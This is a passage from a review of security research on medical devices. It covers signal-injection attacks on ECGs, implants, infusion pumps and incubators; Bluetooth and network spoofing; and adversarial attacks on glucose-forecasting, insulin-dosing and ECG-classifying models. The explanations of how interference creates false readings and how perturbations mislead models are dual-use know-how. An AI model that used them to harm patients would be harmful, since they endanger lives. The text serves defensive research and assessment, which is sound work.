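A sensor's first output is usually a small voltage, which an amplifier enlarges and an analogue-to-digital converter turns into a number. A processor cannot encrypt the reading or attach an authentication code until this conversion is done. Encryption hides the number from outsiders, and the code lets the receiver check that nobody has changed the number since the code was attached. If $v$ is the number and $k$ is a secret key that both devices hold, the sensor sends $v$ with the code $\text{MAC}_k(v)$. The receiver recomputes the code and compares it with the one it received.

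Suppose a baby's skin is at 36.5 °C, and an attacker uses radio interference to shift the voltage in the sensor's wire to one that corresponds to 34.7 °C. The converter outputs 34.7, and the processor encrypts this value and computes a correct authentication code for it, so the receiver's check succeeds. The attacker doesn't need the key because the value was already wrong when the processor received it.

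Interference gets in because wires pick up radio signals whether or not anyone designed them as antennas. Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *Ghost Talk*, describe the result as a sum:

$$s'(t) = s(t) + m(t)$$

Here $s(t)$ is the true signal, $m(t)$ is the attacker's signal, and $s'(t)$ is what the device records. If $m$ is much larger than $s$, the device records mostly $m$. The heart's signal at the skin is about one millivolt, so a weak transmitter can overwhelm it. Digital circuits work at a few volts, so disturbances of that size don't affect them.

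Actuators, which act on the computed output, have the same weakness. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) points out that an actuator, such as a motor, can't authenticate its input and responds to any signal on its wires.

### Radio interference with heart devices

Foo Kune and colleagues connected an ECG machine to a patient simulator set to ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood. When they transmitted a false heartbeat, the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats per minute. They had made the attack easier by disconnecting two of the leads and placing them within 5 cm of the antenna.

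They then tested three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker, using an amplifier of about 10 W. The devices with known dates were from 2005 to 2007. In open air, the false signals stopped all four devices from pacing, at median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 m. The signals also caused one defibrillator to deliver a shock, at a distance of up to 1.67 m.

These distances were shorter in salt water, which the researchers used to approximate the body. With a device and its leads fully submerged, they couldn't stop the pacing at all. With only the lead tips in the water, the range was 3 to 5 cm. In a synthetic torso with a model heart, they stopped one device from pacing at up to 8 cm, but ran only two trials. They never triggered a shock in salt water.

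Foo Kune and colleagues saw no urgent public health risk. That is a fair reading for implanted devices, which the body helps shield from interference, but ECG leads lie outside the body and lack that protection. A worn patch would probably pick up less interference than a hospital ECG machine because its conductors are much shorter, but the study didn't include one.

The paper reports no manufacturer's fix, and there was no single fault to repair. Implants of the time already used shielding, filters and paired conductors. The researchers proposed adding a check that relies on heart muscle being unable to contract again immediately after a beat. A pacemaker could send a small pulse just after each beat it senses, and if the muscle responds, the sensed beat was false. They tried this only on a computer model of the heart.

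### Infrared light and infusion drop counters

Some hospital infusion pumps count drops to check how much fluid they deliver. Each falling drop briefly dims an infrared beam that crosses the drip chamber. In *This ain't your dose*, Park, Son and colleagues (2016) aimed a cheap infrared laser at the drop counters of two pumps with European safety certification.

Constant extra light overwhelmed the receiver, so it no longer registered real drops, and one pump ran faster to compensate. Flickering light made the counter register drops that didn't exist, and both pumps slowed down. Over ten minutes, the first pump delivered up to 3.33 times the intended volume. For the largest shortfall, the paper gives 35% in one place and 45% in another.

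The excess occurred only at slow infusion settings. The second pump's counter was just as easy to blind, but its delivery rate didn't rise. Prolonged constant light also set off an alarm on the first pump, but the researchers found a light pattern that avoided it. They ran most tests from about 10 cm and also succeeded from 12 m, where the narrow beam was hard to aim.

The paper quotes a published set of safety requirements for infusion pumps that calls for an alarm if measured flow exceeds the programmed rate by more than 10% for over 15 minutes. This rule protects patients against a faulty motor, but it relies on the sensor whose readings the researchers manipulated. The motor's speed gives a second estimate of the flow, so a pump that compared the two estimates could have detected the mismatch.

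Park and colleagues suggested enclosing the sensor, raising an alarm when the light is brighter than the pump's own beam could produce, or switching the beam off at random moments to see whether any light remains. They reported no fix by either manufacturer.

### Radio interference with an incubator

An infant incubator heats or cools its cabin to keep the baby's skin at a set temperature. Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, used a 4 W transmitter to alter the skin-temperature reading of a commercial incubator. A falsely low reading made the incubator heat the cabin to 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes, with the antenna up to 1.9 m away. With the antenna 1 m away, they also produced a falsely high reading that made the cabin cool to 29 °C, taking about half an hour to fall below 32 °C.

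No alarm sounded in either case. One alarm compared the falsified skin temperature with the set value, and the researchers kept the two close. Another used a separate air sensor and sounded only above 38.5 °C. The incubator had no alarm for a cold cabin. Nurses check a newborn's temperature by hand, generally every four hours, or every 30 to 60 minutes if the baby is unstable, so the change could happen between two checks. The experiment involved no infants, and the paper bases its account of harm on medical literature about overheating and cold.

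The attack works because amplifiers aren't perfectly linear. Their output contains a small term in the square of the input:

$$v_{\text{out}} = A v + B v^2$$

If the interference is a fast wave $v = V\cos\omega t$, the squared term becomes

$$B V^2 \cos^2 \omega t = \tfrac{1}{2} B V^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} B V^2 \cos 2\omega t$$

The circuit's filters remove the high-frequency parts and leave the constant offset $\tfrac{1}{2}BV^2$. A temperature sensor's true signal is also a nearly constant voltage, so the circuit treats the two alike. From a metre away, Tu and colleagues controlled this offset well enough to make one laboratory sensor's temperature trace spell "HI".

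The offset is proportional to received power, which in open space falls with the square of distance, so doubling the distance should cut the error to a quarter. On the incubator, however, the largest upward error fell only by half, from 8.5 °C at 1 m to 4.2 °C at 2 m. The researchers fed the signal directly into a test circuit and found that the offset levels off at high power. Reflections from the room may also have contributed. Using the inverse-square rule to extrapolate from a close-range measurement could therefore underestimate the attack's strength at longer range.

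Metal panels covered the incubator, but the interference signal entered through gaps such as the control panel. It also passed through a 15 cm wall from the next room when the incubator stood close to that wall. A second sensor may not help much. An industrial test chamber had two temperature sensors in different places, one behind an inner metal panel, and the interference shifted both in a similar way at the same time. One resistance-type sensor was less vulnerable. It showed no stable change under remote interference, and the researchers could alter its readings only by connecting their equipment directly to its circuit.

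Tu and colleagues proposed a circuit that detects the interfering radio signal, and a prototype detected such a signal from 3 m away. They did not report that the manufacturer had fixed the incubator.

More recent work suggests that distance protects sensors less than it seems to. *PowerRadio* (2024) describes an attack on sensors in general that sends interference along electrical wiring, so it can reach a device in another room through a wall socket. Producing a precise false value this way remained difficult.

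### Wireless links from home devices

Encryption and authentication do help against tampering with a reading after the sensor has digitised it, but manufacturers haven't always used them. Akinbi and Raj (2025), in *A systematic security analysis of medical internet of things (MIoT) ecosystems*, tested three portable ECG devices sold to consumers: the Beurer BM 95, the KardiaMobile 6L and the OMRON Complete. They paired each device with an Android phone, recorded ECGs from volunteers, and captured the Bluetooth traffic both from the phone's log and with a separate radio receiver.

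The Beurer device sent heart rate, blood pressure and a user ID without encryption. The other two encrypted their readings but used a form of pairing in which neither device verifies the other's identity, so someone within radio range during the first pairing might obtain the key or pose as one of the devices. Akinbi and Raj describe the encrypted traffic as safe from man-in-the-middle attacks but later list such attacks as a threat to all three devices. They probably mean that the risk lies mainly in the pairing.

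The researchers only listened to the traffic. They concluded that an attacker could inject false readings into the Beurer device's Bluetooth link, but did not try it. The unencrypted readings they captured are solid evidence of a privacy failure and give reasonable grounds to suspect an integrity failure too. Their count of known vulnerabilities is weaker evidence because, by their own description, one of the two they assign to the Beurer device concerns a different type of Bluetooth and newer versions than the device uses.

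After modifying the phone to gain full control of its operating system, the researchers could also read stored ECG results from all three apps. The Kardia app would not run on the modified phone until they hid the modification.

Akinbi and Raj recommend a newer pairing method, but write that a device's Bluetooth version can't be updated because it depends on the built-in hardware. A manufacturer could in principle encrypt the readings in its own software before sending them over Bluetooth. They report no response from the manufacturers.

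Older attacks on wireless links were more direct but mostly targeted commands. Park and colleagues describe how Halperin and colleagues (2008) attacked an implantable defibrillator's radio link, and how security researcher Barnaby Jack found a way to make wireless insulin pumps repeatedly deliver their maximum dose.

*GlucOS* (2024) describes a security system for automated insulin delivery and includes a test on a marketed insulin pump attached to a stuffed animal. The researchers altered the software that communicates with the pump so that it added, dropped and changed insulin commands, and their check detected every manipulation. Such a check can confirm that the pump received the intended command, but that command can still be wrong if it is based on a false glucose reading.

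### Hospital monitors and pumps on a network

In many hospitals, bedside monitors send vital signs to a central station, where one person watches several patients. For *80 to 0 in Under 5 Seconds* (2018), researchers at the security company McAfee bought a monitor and a central station on eBay and used a simulator to supply the heartbeat. Both devices dated from about 2004, but several local hospitals confirmed that they still used these models.

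The monitor sent its data unencrypted. The researchers used a computer on the same network to change the heart rate shown on the central station as the data arrived, while the bedside monitor still showed the true value. They also replaced the monitor with a small computer that sent a steady, normal rhythm. In a hospital, this could hide a patient's collapse from anyone watching only the central station.

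The attack required access to the network and knowledge of how the two devices communicated. A doctor who advised the company thought that brief false rhythms could lead to extra tests, a longer stay or unneeded drugs, but the researchers didn't test this on staff. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer and recommended encryption, authentication and an isolated network. The article doesn't mention a fix.

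McKee and Laulheret (2021) found weaknesses in a B. Braun infusion pump that could let an attacker, without authentication, change what a patient receives the next time the pump is used. They told the company in January 2021, and it worked on the mitigations they proposed. Lu and colleagues (2025), whose abstract appears in IVTEAM's *Infusion pump cybersecurity issues*, altered the operation of an open-source syringe pump by flooding it with network traffic. They say this could give a patient too much or too little of a drug.

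Studies of detection software often assume that attackers have this kind of access. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), for example, assumes that an attacker can intercept unencrypted hospital traffic, take over a gateway that connects devices to the network, or impersonate a wearable sensor over Bluetooth. McAfee's test supports the first assumption, at least for old equipment. Akinbi and Raj's test only partly supports the third, because they never sent a false reading.

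### From a false signal to a wrong prediction

*Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021) describes a physical test that did include the model, a neural network that estimated heart rate from video of people's faces. Researchers shone a low-power light on the faces during filming and used a pulse oximeter to measure the true heart rate. Under the light, the network's average error was 26.9 beats per minute, more than 425 times its error without the attack.

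The researchers were much less successful at making the network report a heart rate of their choice than at disrupting its estimates. The estimates missed the chosen targets by 84 beats per minute on average, partly because one target was an impossible 300.

How well an attacker can control a reading probably depends on the signal. A temperature is one slowly changing number, and a drop counter registers only whether a drop has passed, but an ECG model analyses the shape of a whole trace. Foo Kune and colleagues made a defibrillator in open air detect fibrillation by transmitting a recording of a real episode, but the false signal had to be stronger than the heart's own. An evasion attack instead needs a small change that is precise at every point of the trace. None of these experiments showed that an attacker could produce such a change by interfering with the sensor.

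## Simulated false readings in glucose prediction and insulin dosing

A security team can safely falsify the temperature of an empty incubator, but it can't safely send false glucose readings to a person wearing an insulin pump. In *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, a review of 76 papers on attacks and defences, Niu and Lam (2025) write that clinical data from suspected attacks are also rare and hard to label. Researchers therefore alter readings in stored patient data, or connect an insulin controller to a computer model of a patient.

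### From a wrong reading to a wrong dose

The simple correction rule used earlier gives one unit of insulin for every 50 mg/dL above a target of 110 mg/dL, so a reading that is 50 mg/dL too high adds one unneeded unit. If the patient's glucose is already at the target, that unit lowers it to 60 mg/dL, below the usual low-glucose threshold of 70 mg/dL.

If the error lasts, a closed loop keeps glucose there. Let $G_n$ be true glucose at the $n$th decision and $b$ the constant error, so that the controller receives $G_n + b$. Suppose each decision corrects a fraction $a$ of the gap between the reading and the target, and the insulin finishes acting before the next decision:

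$$G_{n+1} = G_n - a\,(G_n + b - 110)$$

Glucose stops changing when the bracket equals zero, which happens at $G = 110 - b$. With an error of +50, that is 60 mg/dL. The fraction $a$ affects only how fast glucose gets there. With $a = 0.5$, the first five decisions look like this:

| Decision | True glucose (mg/dL) | Sensor reading (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 160 |
| 2 | 85 | 135 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 122.5 |
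| 4 | 66 | 116 |
| 5 | 63 | 113 |

The display would show a high reading returning smoothly to target. The problem becomes visible when someone fits an accurate sensor and the reading drops from about 110 to about 60.

The equation includes the size of the error but not its cause, so the patient's glucose settles at 60 mg/dL whether a faulty sensor or an intruder adds 50 mg/dL to the reading. If the error grows by 5 mg/dL a day, the level where glucose settles falls by 5 mg/dL a day and reaches 70 mg/dL after eight days.

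The direction of the error matters more, because low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose. *GlucOS* describes how severe lows can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness or death within hours. That system aims to keep users low less than 4% of the time, as the American Diabetes Association recommends. A sensor that reads 50 mg/dL too low makes the loop settle at 160 mg/dL, which is higher than intended but still inside the usual 70–180 range. A sensor that always reads 50 mg/dL too high would keep the patient in the equation low all the time.

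### Safeguards that the simple rule omits

The first omission is insulin on board, the insulin from earlier doses that hasn't acted yet. Rapid-acting insulin takes at least ten minutes to start working, so a sensor stuck 50 mg/dL too high would still read 160 five and ten minutes after the first dose. The rule would give a unit each time. Three units lower this patient's glucose by 150 mg/dL, which is more than the patient has. Real controllers subtract insulin on board:

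$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{reading} - 110}{50} - \text{insulin on board}$$

The second and third doses are now zero, which prevents insulin from building up but doesn't remove the error. Once the first unit has acted, the controller again brings the reading to 110 and the patient's actual glucose to 60.

Niu and Lam list two further protections in marketed systems. Pumps have preset limits on dose size and infusion rate, and some systems, such as the Medtronic 780G, suspend insulin when glucose falls below a threshold. A limit of 0.1 units every five minutes would spread the unneeded unit over 50 minutes, which gives the patient time to notice symptoms or check with a finger-prick, but the loop would still drive true glucose toward 60. Suspension depends on the same sensor, so a falsely high reading delays it. With an error of +50, a threshold of 70 takes effect only when true glucose reaches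 20.

That leaves the patient as the independent check. Niu and Lam point out that user manuals make patients responsible for monitoring their devices, which is unrealistic while they sleep. They also describe attacks that leave the glucose reading unchanged. For example, an intruder could register a meal that the patient didn't eat, and the controller would dose for it. *GlucOS* considers an attack in which all the readings are accurate, but someone serves the user food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate to mislead a glucose-forecasting model.

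### Forecasts pushed into the high range

Machine learning adds a forecast between the glucose reading and the insulin dose, and Elnawawy and colleagues tested whether false readings could corrupt that forecast. They used the 2020 part of OhioT1DM, a public dataset on people with type 1 diabetes. That part covers six patients over eight weeks, with a record about every five minutes, and includes CGM readings, finger-prick results, insulin doses, carbohydrates, heart rate and sleep. Each patient contributed about 10,000 records for training and 2,500 for testing.

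The published glucose predictor they attacked was a recurrent neural network, which processes a series of readings in order and carries information from one to the next. The researchers tested one model for each patient and one trained on all six. Without an attack, the typical forecast error averaged about 18.3 mg/dL across these seven models, and the worst had an error of about 21. (This is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight.)

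The simulated attacker could see meals, insulin doses and finger-prick results but could change only the CGM values. A search program tried changes to find ones that would turn a normal or low forecast into a high one. Elnawawy and colleagues defined "high" as more than 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient and more than 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal. The false readings had to lie between the relevant threshold and 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the dataset.

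The table gives the share of cases in which the attack produced a high forecast.

| True state | Situation | Most resistant patient | Least resistant patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

Patient 5 was the least resistant to the attack throughout. Patient 2 was the most resistant when glucose was normal, and patient 3 when it was low. The attack worked better on fasting patients because it needed a smaller change to cross their lower threshold. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that some patients' richer histories made their models more resistant, but they didn't test this.

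### What the percentages mean for a dose

A true reading of 65 mg/dL could be changed only to 125 or higher, or to 180 or higher after a meal. The researchers call the altered values physiologically valid, but the limits they describe apply to each value, not to how fast readings change. A jump from 65 to 180 between two readings would satisfy those limits, although the simple rate check described earlier would reject it.

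A forecasting model that receives high readings should forecast high glucose. The attacks' 100% success rate on patient 5 therefore shows that the model relied on its sensor, as any conventional controller does, and isn't strong evidence of a weakness peculiar to neural networks. It is harder to explain why 72% of the attacks on patient 3's low readings after meals failed, even though the false values were all in the high range. Perhaps this patient's model gave more weight to recent insulin and meals.

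Forecasts that count as "high" can also lead to very different doses. Under the simple rule, a fasting forecast of 126 mg/dL counts as a successful attack but leads to a dose of only 0.32 units, which would lower a true value of 110 to 94. The ordinary forecast error of 18 mg/dL can change the dose by slightly more than 0.32 units. A forecast of 181 after a meal leads to a dose of 1.42 units, which would lower the same patient from 110 to 39. If true glucose is already 65, even 0.32 units would lower it to 49. So the results for low readings and for meals support the researchers' warning about overdoses better than the fasting results for normal readings do.

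The dataset can't show how a patient's glucose would respond to a wrong dose. If a false forecast led to an extra unit of insulin, the next stored reading would still be the one the patient had that day. The experiment therefore can't measure how far glucose would have fallen, or how long the false readings would have to last to cause harm. It also didn't include a pump with dose limits or a patient who might refuse the dose. In the version of the system that *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes, the patient approves each dose before the pump delivers it.

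Some evidence supports the assumption that an attacker can alter readings. Niu and Lam report that in 2017 Reverberi and Oswald forged readings from the Dexcom G4, a marketed CGM whose wireless protocol had no cryptographic protection. The search for which readings to change is a bigger obstacle. It ranks candidate changes by their effect on the model, so a real attacker would need to query the app's model many times or build a good copy. Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system when they published.

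Six people are too few to tell how common patients like patient 5 are. The 2025 study repeated the attack on the other six people in OhioT1DM and again found wide differences between them. It also scored the risk at each moment by multiplying the squared change in the forecast by a severity weight. The weight is 64 when low glucose is forecast as high and 32 when normal glucose is forecast as high. Changing a forecast from 90 to 210 mg/dL scores $32 \times 120^2 = 460{,}800$. The researchers chose the weights themselves because they had no access to clinical specialists.

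These scores put three of the 12 patients in a less vulnerable group. Two of the three had the highest ratios of normal to abnormal readings in their halves of the dataset, which suggests that steadier glucose makes a forecast harder to corrupt. The pattern isn't firm, because Patient 3, whose forecasts had best resisted the attack on low readings, was in the more vulnerable group.

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to attackers who know the model's parameters, and used the results to train detectors. The attacker doesn't know that a detector is present and doesn't try to avoid it.

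### Much smaller changes

Changes of a few mg/dL would be harder to notice. In a 2021 study that Niu and Lam summarise, Kashyap and colleagues found that random false data could shift the output of neural-network glucose models by 10–20 mg/dL, about the same as ordinary forecast error. With the simple rule, that would change the dose by 0.2 to 0.4 units. They also computed the smallest changes that made the model forecast high glucose. This could take as little as 60 milliseconds, far less than the five minutes between readings, but it required the model's parameters or good estimates of them.

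Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026), in *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, update their 2024 work on RL4BG, a controller that learns by reinforcement, meaning that it tries many dosing decisions on simulated patients and adjusts towards those that score well. They tested sensor failures and subtle, prolonged errors, both of which they say could result from natural faults or tampering. According to Niu and Lam's summary of the 2024 work, errors of only ±1 mg/dL caused disproportionate harm over time. A false reading of 400 mg/dL, the maximum, led to dangerously low glucose in more than 40% of cases within a few hours.

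An error of 1 mg/dL changes the simple rule's dose by 0.02 units. If an error that small causes serious harm when a learned controller sets the dose, the controller must sometimes respond to nearly identical readings with quite different doses. The simple rule and the closed-loop equation don't have this weakness, and it is better evidence of a risk specific to machine learning than the forecasts that followed large false readings. The evidence comes from one research controller in simulation, though, and marketed pumps still mostly use conventional control.

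### Altered doses

An attacker could also change the insulin dose without altering the glucose readings. Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection using interval-based temporal patterns*, using 225,780 log records from the pumps and CGMs of 47 people with type 1 diabetes, 34 of them children. The records came from two clinics at an Israeli hospital and covered four years.

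The attack is tailored to each patient because the same extra unit of insulin affects people differently. The researchers built a method that predicts, with nearly 90% accuracy, how a patient's glucose will respond to a given dose. They used it to create false records in which an altered dose is followed by the glucose values it would probably have produced in that patient. The dose was too high in some records and too low in others.

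Several kinds of detector were trained to tell false records from real ones. Overdoses were easier to detect than underdoses, with an AUROC more than 25% higher. Both attacks were harder to detect in children than in adults. Training separate models for adults and children worked best for detecting overdoses, while training one model on everyone worked best for underdoses. Underdoses may be harder to detect partly because too little insulin lets glucose drift upwards, which a forgotten meal announcement can also do.

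The detection results depend on the prediction method, because the detector was given real glucose readings after real doses and predicted readings after false ones. It may therefore have learned to recognise patterns produced by the prediction method, which would be absent from a real patient's response, instead of the attack. The study also covers only background insulin at night, as Niu and Lam note, and leaves out meals and the larger doses that go with them. It supports the idea that an attacker could tailor a harmful dose to one person while staying within general limits, but it does not establish how often a detector would catch such a dose.

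### Closed loops with virtual patients

Unlike stored data, a simulated patient responds to the insulin it receives. Homa Alemzadeh's group at the University of Virginia connected two controllers to simulated patients. One controller was OpenAPS, open-source software that some patients use to run their own pumps. The simulated patients came from Glucosym, which has models of ten real adults, and the UVA-Padova simulator, which the FDA accepts for testing controllers before clinical trials. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set-up, and *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) used it again for a test of the same size.

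Each run covered about 12.5 hours in five-minute steps, without meals or exercise, as on a night after dinner. Partway through, the software introduced one temporary error in either the glucose value or the insulin rate. A glucose error could add or subtract 32 or 64 mg/dL, freeze the reading, or replace it with 80 or 175 mg/dL. All false values stayed within the range that the controller accepts. Seven starting glucose levels, with several error start times and durations, produced 882 runs for each of 20 patients, or 17,640 in each study.

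In the 2023 study, glucose left the 70–180 mg/dL range in 6,545 runs, about 37%. Most of the simulated errors did not cause a hazard, probably because some were short, some pushed glucose in a harmless direction, and the controllers recovered once the error ended. In the closed-loop equation, by contrast, every lasting error does lasting damage. "Hazard" here includes even a brief rise to 181 mg/dL, which is far less urgent than a fall to 40.

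The simulated runs included no meals, and each error occurred once and then stopped. A week of slow sensor drift, or an intruder who keeps a false offset in place, would look quite different. The 37% therefore describes this mixture of errors and does not estimate how often a false reading harms a pump user.

The group used the same injected errors to represent both accidental faults and attacks. An added offset might represent a memory fault and a reading forced to its maximum an attack, but the virtual patient responds only to the insulin delivered. This is the strongest reason to study drift and manipulation together at the dosing stage, where the patient's risk depends on the error's size, direction and duration.

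*KnowSafe* also tested a safety engine placed between the controller and the pump. Neural networks forecast glucose about 30 minutes and two hours ahead. If a forecast leaves the safe range, the engine plans a return to that range and replaces the controller's doses. Training penalises the networks for actions that break medical rules, such as failing to raise insulin when glucose is high and rising while insulin on board is low and falling. With the engine, 92.8% of the runs that would have become hazardous returned to the target range, against 50.9% with rules alone and 52.7% with a purely data-driven method. The group's 2021 monitor, which used a cruder correction, prevented 54% of hazards, though that study measured success differently.

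These results exclude much of the problem because they assume that the safety engine receives the correct sensor reading and that errors enter only later, inside the controller. If the sensor itself reads 50 mg/dL too high, both the engine and the controller receive the false value, and a patient at 60 mg/dL appears to be at 110. Zhou and colleagues assume that a separate detector catches such errors first.

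Virtual patients are also easier to forecast than real ones. The short-range forecasts had a typical error of 0.38 mg/dL in Glucosym and 2.85 mg/dL in UVA-Padova, whose simulated sensor adds noise. When the researchers trained and tested the network on records from real pump users, its error was 6.35 mg/dL on one dataset and 7.69 mg/dL on another. They couldn't test the corrections on those records, because the records don't show how patients would have responded to a different dose.

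In simulations by Walenda and colleagues (2023), summarised by Niu and Lam, repeating old insulin pump commands did the most harm when the repeated doses were large. Blocking commands did the most harm when doses were low and rising, and it kept glucose out of range for longer than repeating them did. Blocking can therefore be the more damaging attack, even though it needs no knowledge of the patient or the algorithm.

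### A real sensor in the loop

Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, replaced the simulated sensor with a real one. They mounted a commercial CGM in a small chamber, and computer-controlled pumps mixed glucose and salt solutions to match a virtual patient's glucose, updated every minute. The CGM sent its readings through a phone to OpenAPS. The virtual patient then received the resulting insulin dose, and its new glucose level set the next mixture.

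Without an attack, the CGM's readings differed from the virtual patient's glucose by 3.6% on average. The researchers then used their own phone app to overwrite the sensor's readings with higher ones for part of the run. OpenAPS responded with more insulin than in the normal run, and the average difference rose to 18.8%. CGMs typically shut down when their readings change in a way that suggests a fault, but this one kept working. When the attack briefly lapsed, it transmitted correct values, which shows that the sensor was still measuring properly.

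Most laboratory attacks on monitors and pumps went no further than producing a false reading. In this experiment, a false reading on a marketed sensor changed the dose that a controller calculated. The test used one virtual adult, one 60 g meal and three repetitions, with no physical pump. The researchers report a larger dose and infer that it could endanger life if nobody noticed, but they don't report that the virtual patient's glucose became dangerously low. They disclosed the attack to the manufacturer.

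This attack also weakens the check that compares the value stored on the sensor with the one on the phone, because the app overwrote the readings on the sensor. The two records could agree, and the error would look like an ageing sensor. Sudden returns to the true value during lapses in the attack would be a better clue.

An overall accuracy figure would also be of little help in detecting the attack. The sensor's average error during the attack stayed below 20%, the clinical limit that Bird and colleagues cite for a CGM.

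## Attacks on models that read heart signals and vital signs

An electrocardiogram (ECG) gives an attacker far more values to alter than a single glucose reading does. A 30-second trace recorded at 300 samples a second contains 9,000 voltages, and a neural network that classifies heart rhythms uses all of them. In an evasion attack, someone who knows the network can work out which way to move each voltage, as in the earlier gradient example, and thousands of tiny shifts can together change the diagnosis.

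### Making the change look like a heartbeat

The simplest gradient attack moves every voltage in an ECG up or down by the same small amount. Neighbouring voltages, about three milliseconds apart, often move in opposite directions, so the altered trace jumps between them. Clinicians read an ECG as a line, where these jumps appear as small square steps that no heart produces. The same kind of change is hard to see in a photograph because it only slightly alters the shade of each pixel.

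Averaging each shift with its neighbours smooths out the steps, but it can also weaken the attack. Suppose the attack shifts successive voltages by +10, −10, +10, −10 and so on, in arbitrary units. A five-sample average turns these shifts into +2, −2, +2, −2, which reduces the steps from 20 to 4 but also removes most of the attack's strength. Ten shifts of +10 followed by ten of −10 lose much less. After averaging, the pattern goes from +10 to −10 through 6, 2, −2 and −6, so its steps are also only 4, but most of the shifts keep their full size.

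The attacker therefore has to look for a pattern that does the most damage after averaging. Han, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, did this by building the averaging into the search:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta \circledast K_i$$

Here $x$ is the true trace, $\theta$ is the raw pattern, each $K_i$ is a set of averaging weights of a different width, and $\circledast$ applies the weights along the trace. The search adjusts $\theta$ within a fixed limit.

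*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) describes another way to produce believable ECG traces. One network compresses the ECG, the researchers alter the compressed version, and a second network turns it back into a trace. The second network tends to produce only plausible heartbeats.

### What clinicians saw

*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, the 2019 preprint of the Han study, used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a public competition, each labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), another rhythm or noise. The attack targeted the 13-layer network that had won the competition. Before the attack, the network classified about 88% of the test recordings correctly. The attack changed its classification of 74% of those.

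Two doctors, one of them a heart-rhythm specialist, then compared 250 altered traces with their originals. On average they put both traces in the same class for 246.5 of the 250 pairs, so the changes that misled the network rarely changed the doctors' diagnosis. The doctors also tried to pick out the altered trace in each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with the unsmoothed attack and 62% with the smoothed one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

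Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, attacked a deeper network trained on the same dataset. They measured how visible a change $\delta$ was by how unevenly it moved from one sample to the next:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \operatorname{var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1})$$

A constant offset scores zero because it doesn't change the shape of the trace. A steady ramp also scores zero, and it would look like the slow baseline wander that ECG machines routinely filter out. Chen and colleagues took 1,300 recordings that the network had classified correctly and tried to make it misclassify each one as each of the three other classes. They succeeded 99.9% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 74%, because Han and colleagues capped the size of the change, while Chen and colleagues kept it as small as they could without a cap.

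Three cardiologists read a mix of 12 original traces and 36 altered versions, and gave every altered trace the same label as its original. They took the small disturbances for instrument noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cardiologists judged mainly by the intervals between peaks, which the attack had barely changed.

Both studies tested small groups of doctors, but their results agree. A doctor who looks at the altered trace will probably reach the right diagnosis and overrule the software. But long recordings are useful because software selects which parts a doctor sees. If an attack makes the software label atrial fibrillation as "normal", a doctor may never look at that part of the trace.

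### From a stored file to a live signal

Both attacks altered files on a computer. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that the Han group thought a hacker would struggle to repeat the work on data from a real device such as a smartphone. An attacker who controls the phone or the server could replace a file, as the tests of ECG apps described earlier suggest. Adding the pattern by radio while the heart is beating is harder, because the attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts, the machine filters its input, and the next heartbeat differs from the one used to compute the pattern.

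Chen and colleagues tried to allow for all of this in simulation. They computed a pattern from one recording, filtered it, and added it to 100 other recordings of the same class at 200 random time offsets. The success rate was above 97% for every pair of original and target class. Shortening the pattern, so that an attacker would need to transmit for less time, usually lowered the success rate a lot.

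The researchers didn't transmit anything because they lacked equipment such as a patient simulator. A pattern added inside a computer keeps its shape, but the leads and the amplifier would distort a transmitted one. The researchers also set a minimum size for these patterns so that each would work on unseen recordings. The cardiologists judged only the smaller changes made to stored files.

The pattern may still work if it arrives imperfectly. Han and colleagues added random noise to one altered trace 1,000 times, smoothed the result each time, and found that the network misread all 1,000 versions. The same procedure produced misread traces for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked successfully. The noise was small and within the original limit, so this was a much gentler test than a radio link.

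The pulse experiment described earlier did send its attack through a real sensor into a neural network, and it disrupted the heart-rate estimates far more easily than it steered them toward chosen values. ECG attacks would probably follow the same pattern. Corrupting a reading through the sensor looks feasible, but none of these studies demonstrated forcing a particular diagnosis that way.

An attacker with access to the data could also replace a patient's trace with someone else's. Chen and colleagues point out that ECGs are almost as individual as fingerprints, so a system could catch the swap by comparing the trace with the patient's earlier recordings. This check may miss small evasion changes, which leave the patient's own features in place. For shorter edits, *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) reports more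 than 98% average accuracy at detecting simulated tampering that lasted under a second, in ECGs from 54 people doing seven activities.

### Attacking a model without its parameters

The 74% and 99.9% figures both come from white-box attacks. A more realistic attacker would compute the pattern on a substitute model, and that pattern might not work on the real one.

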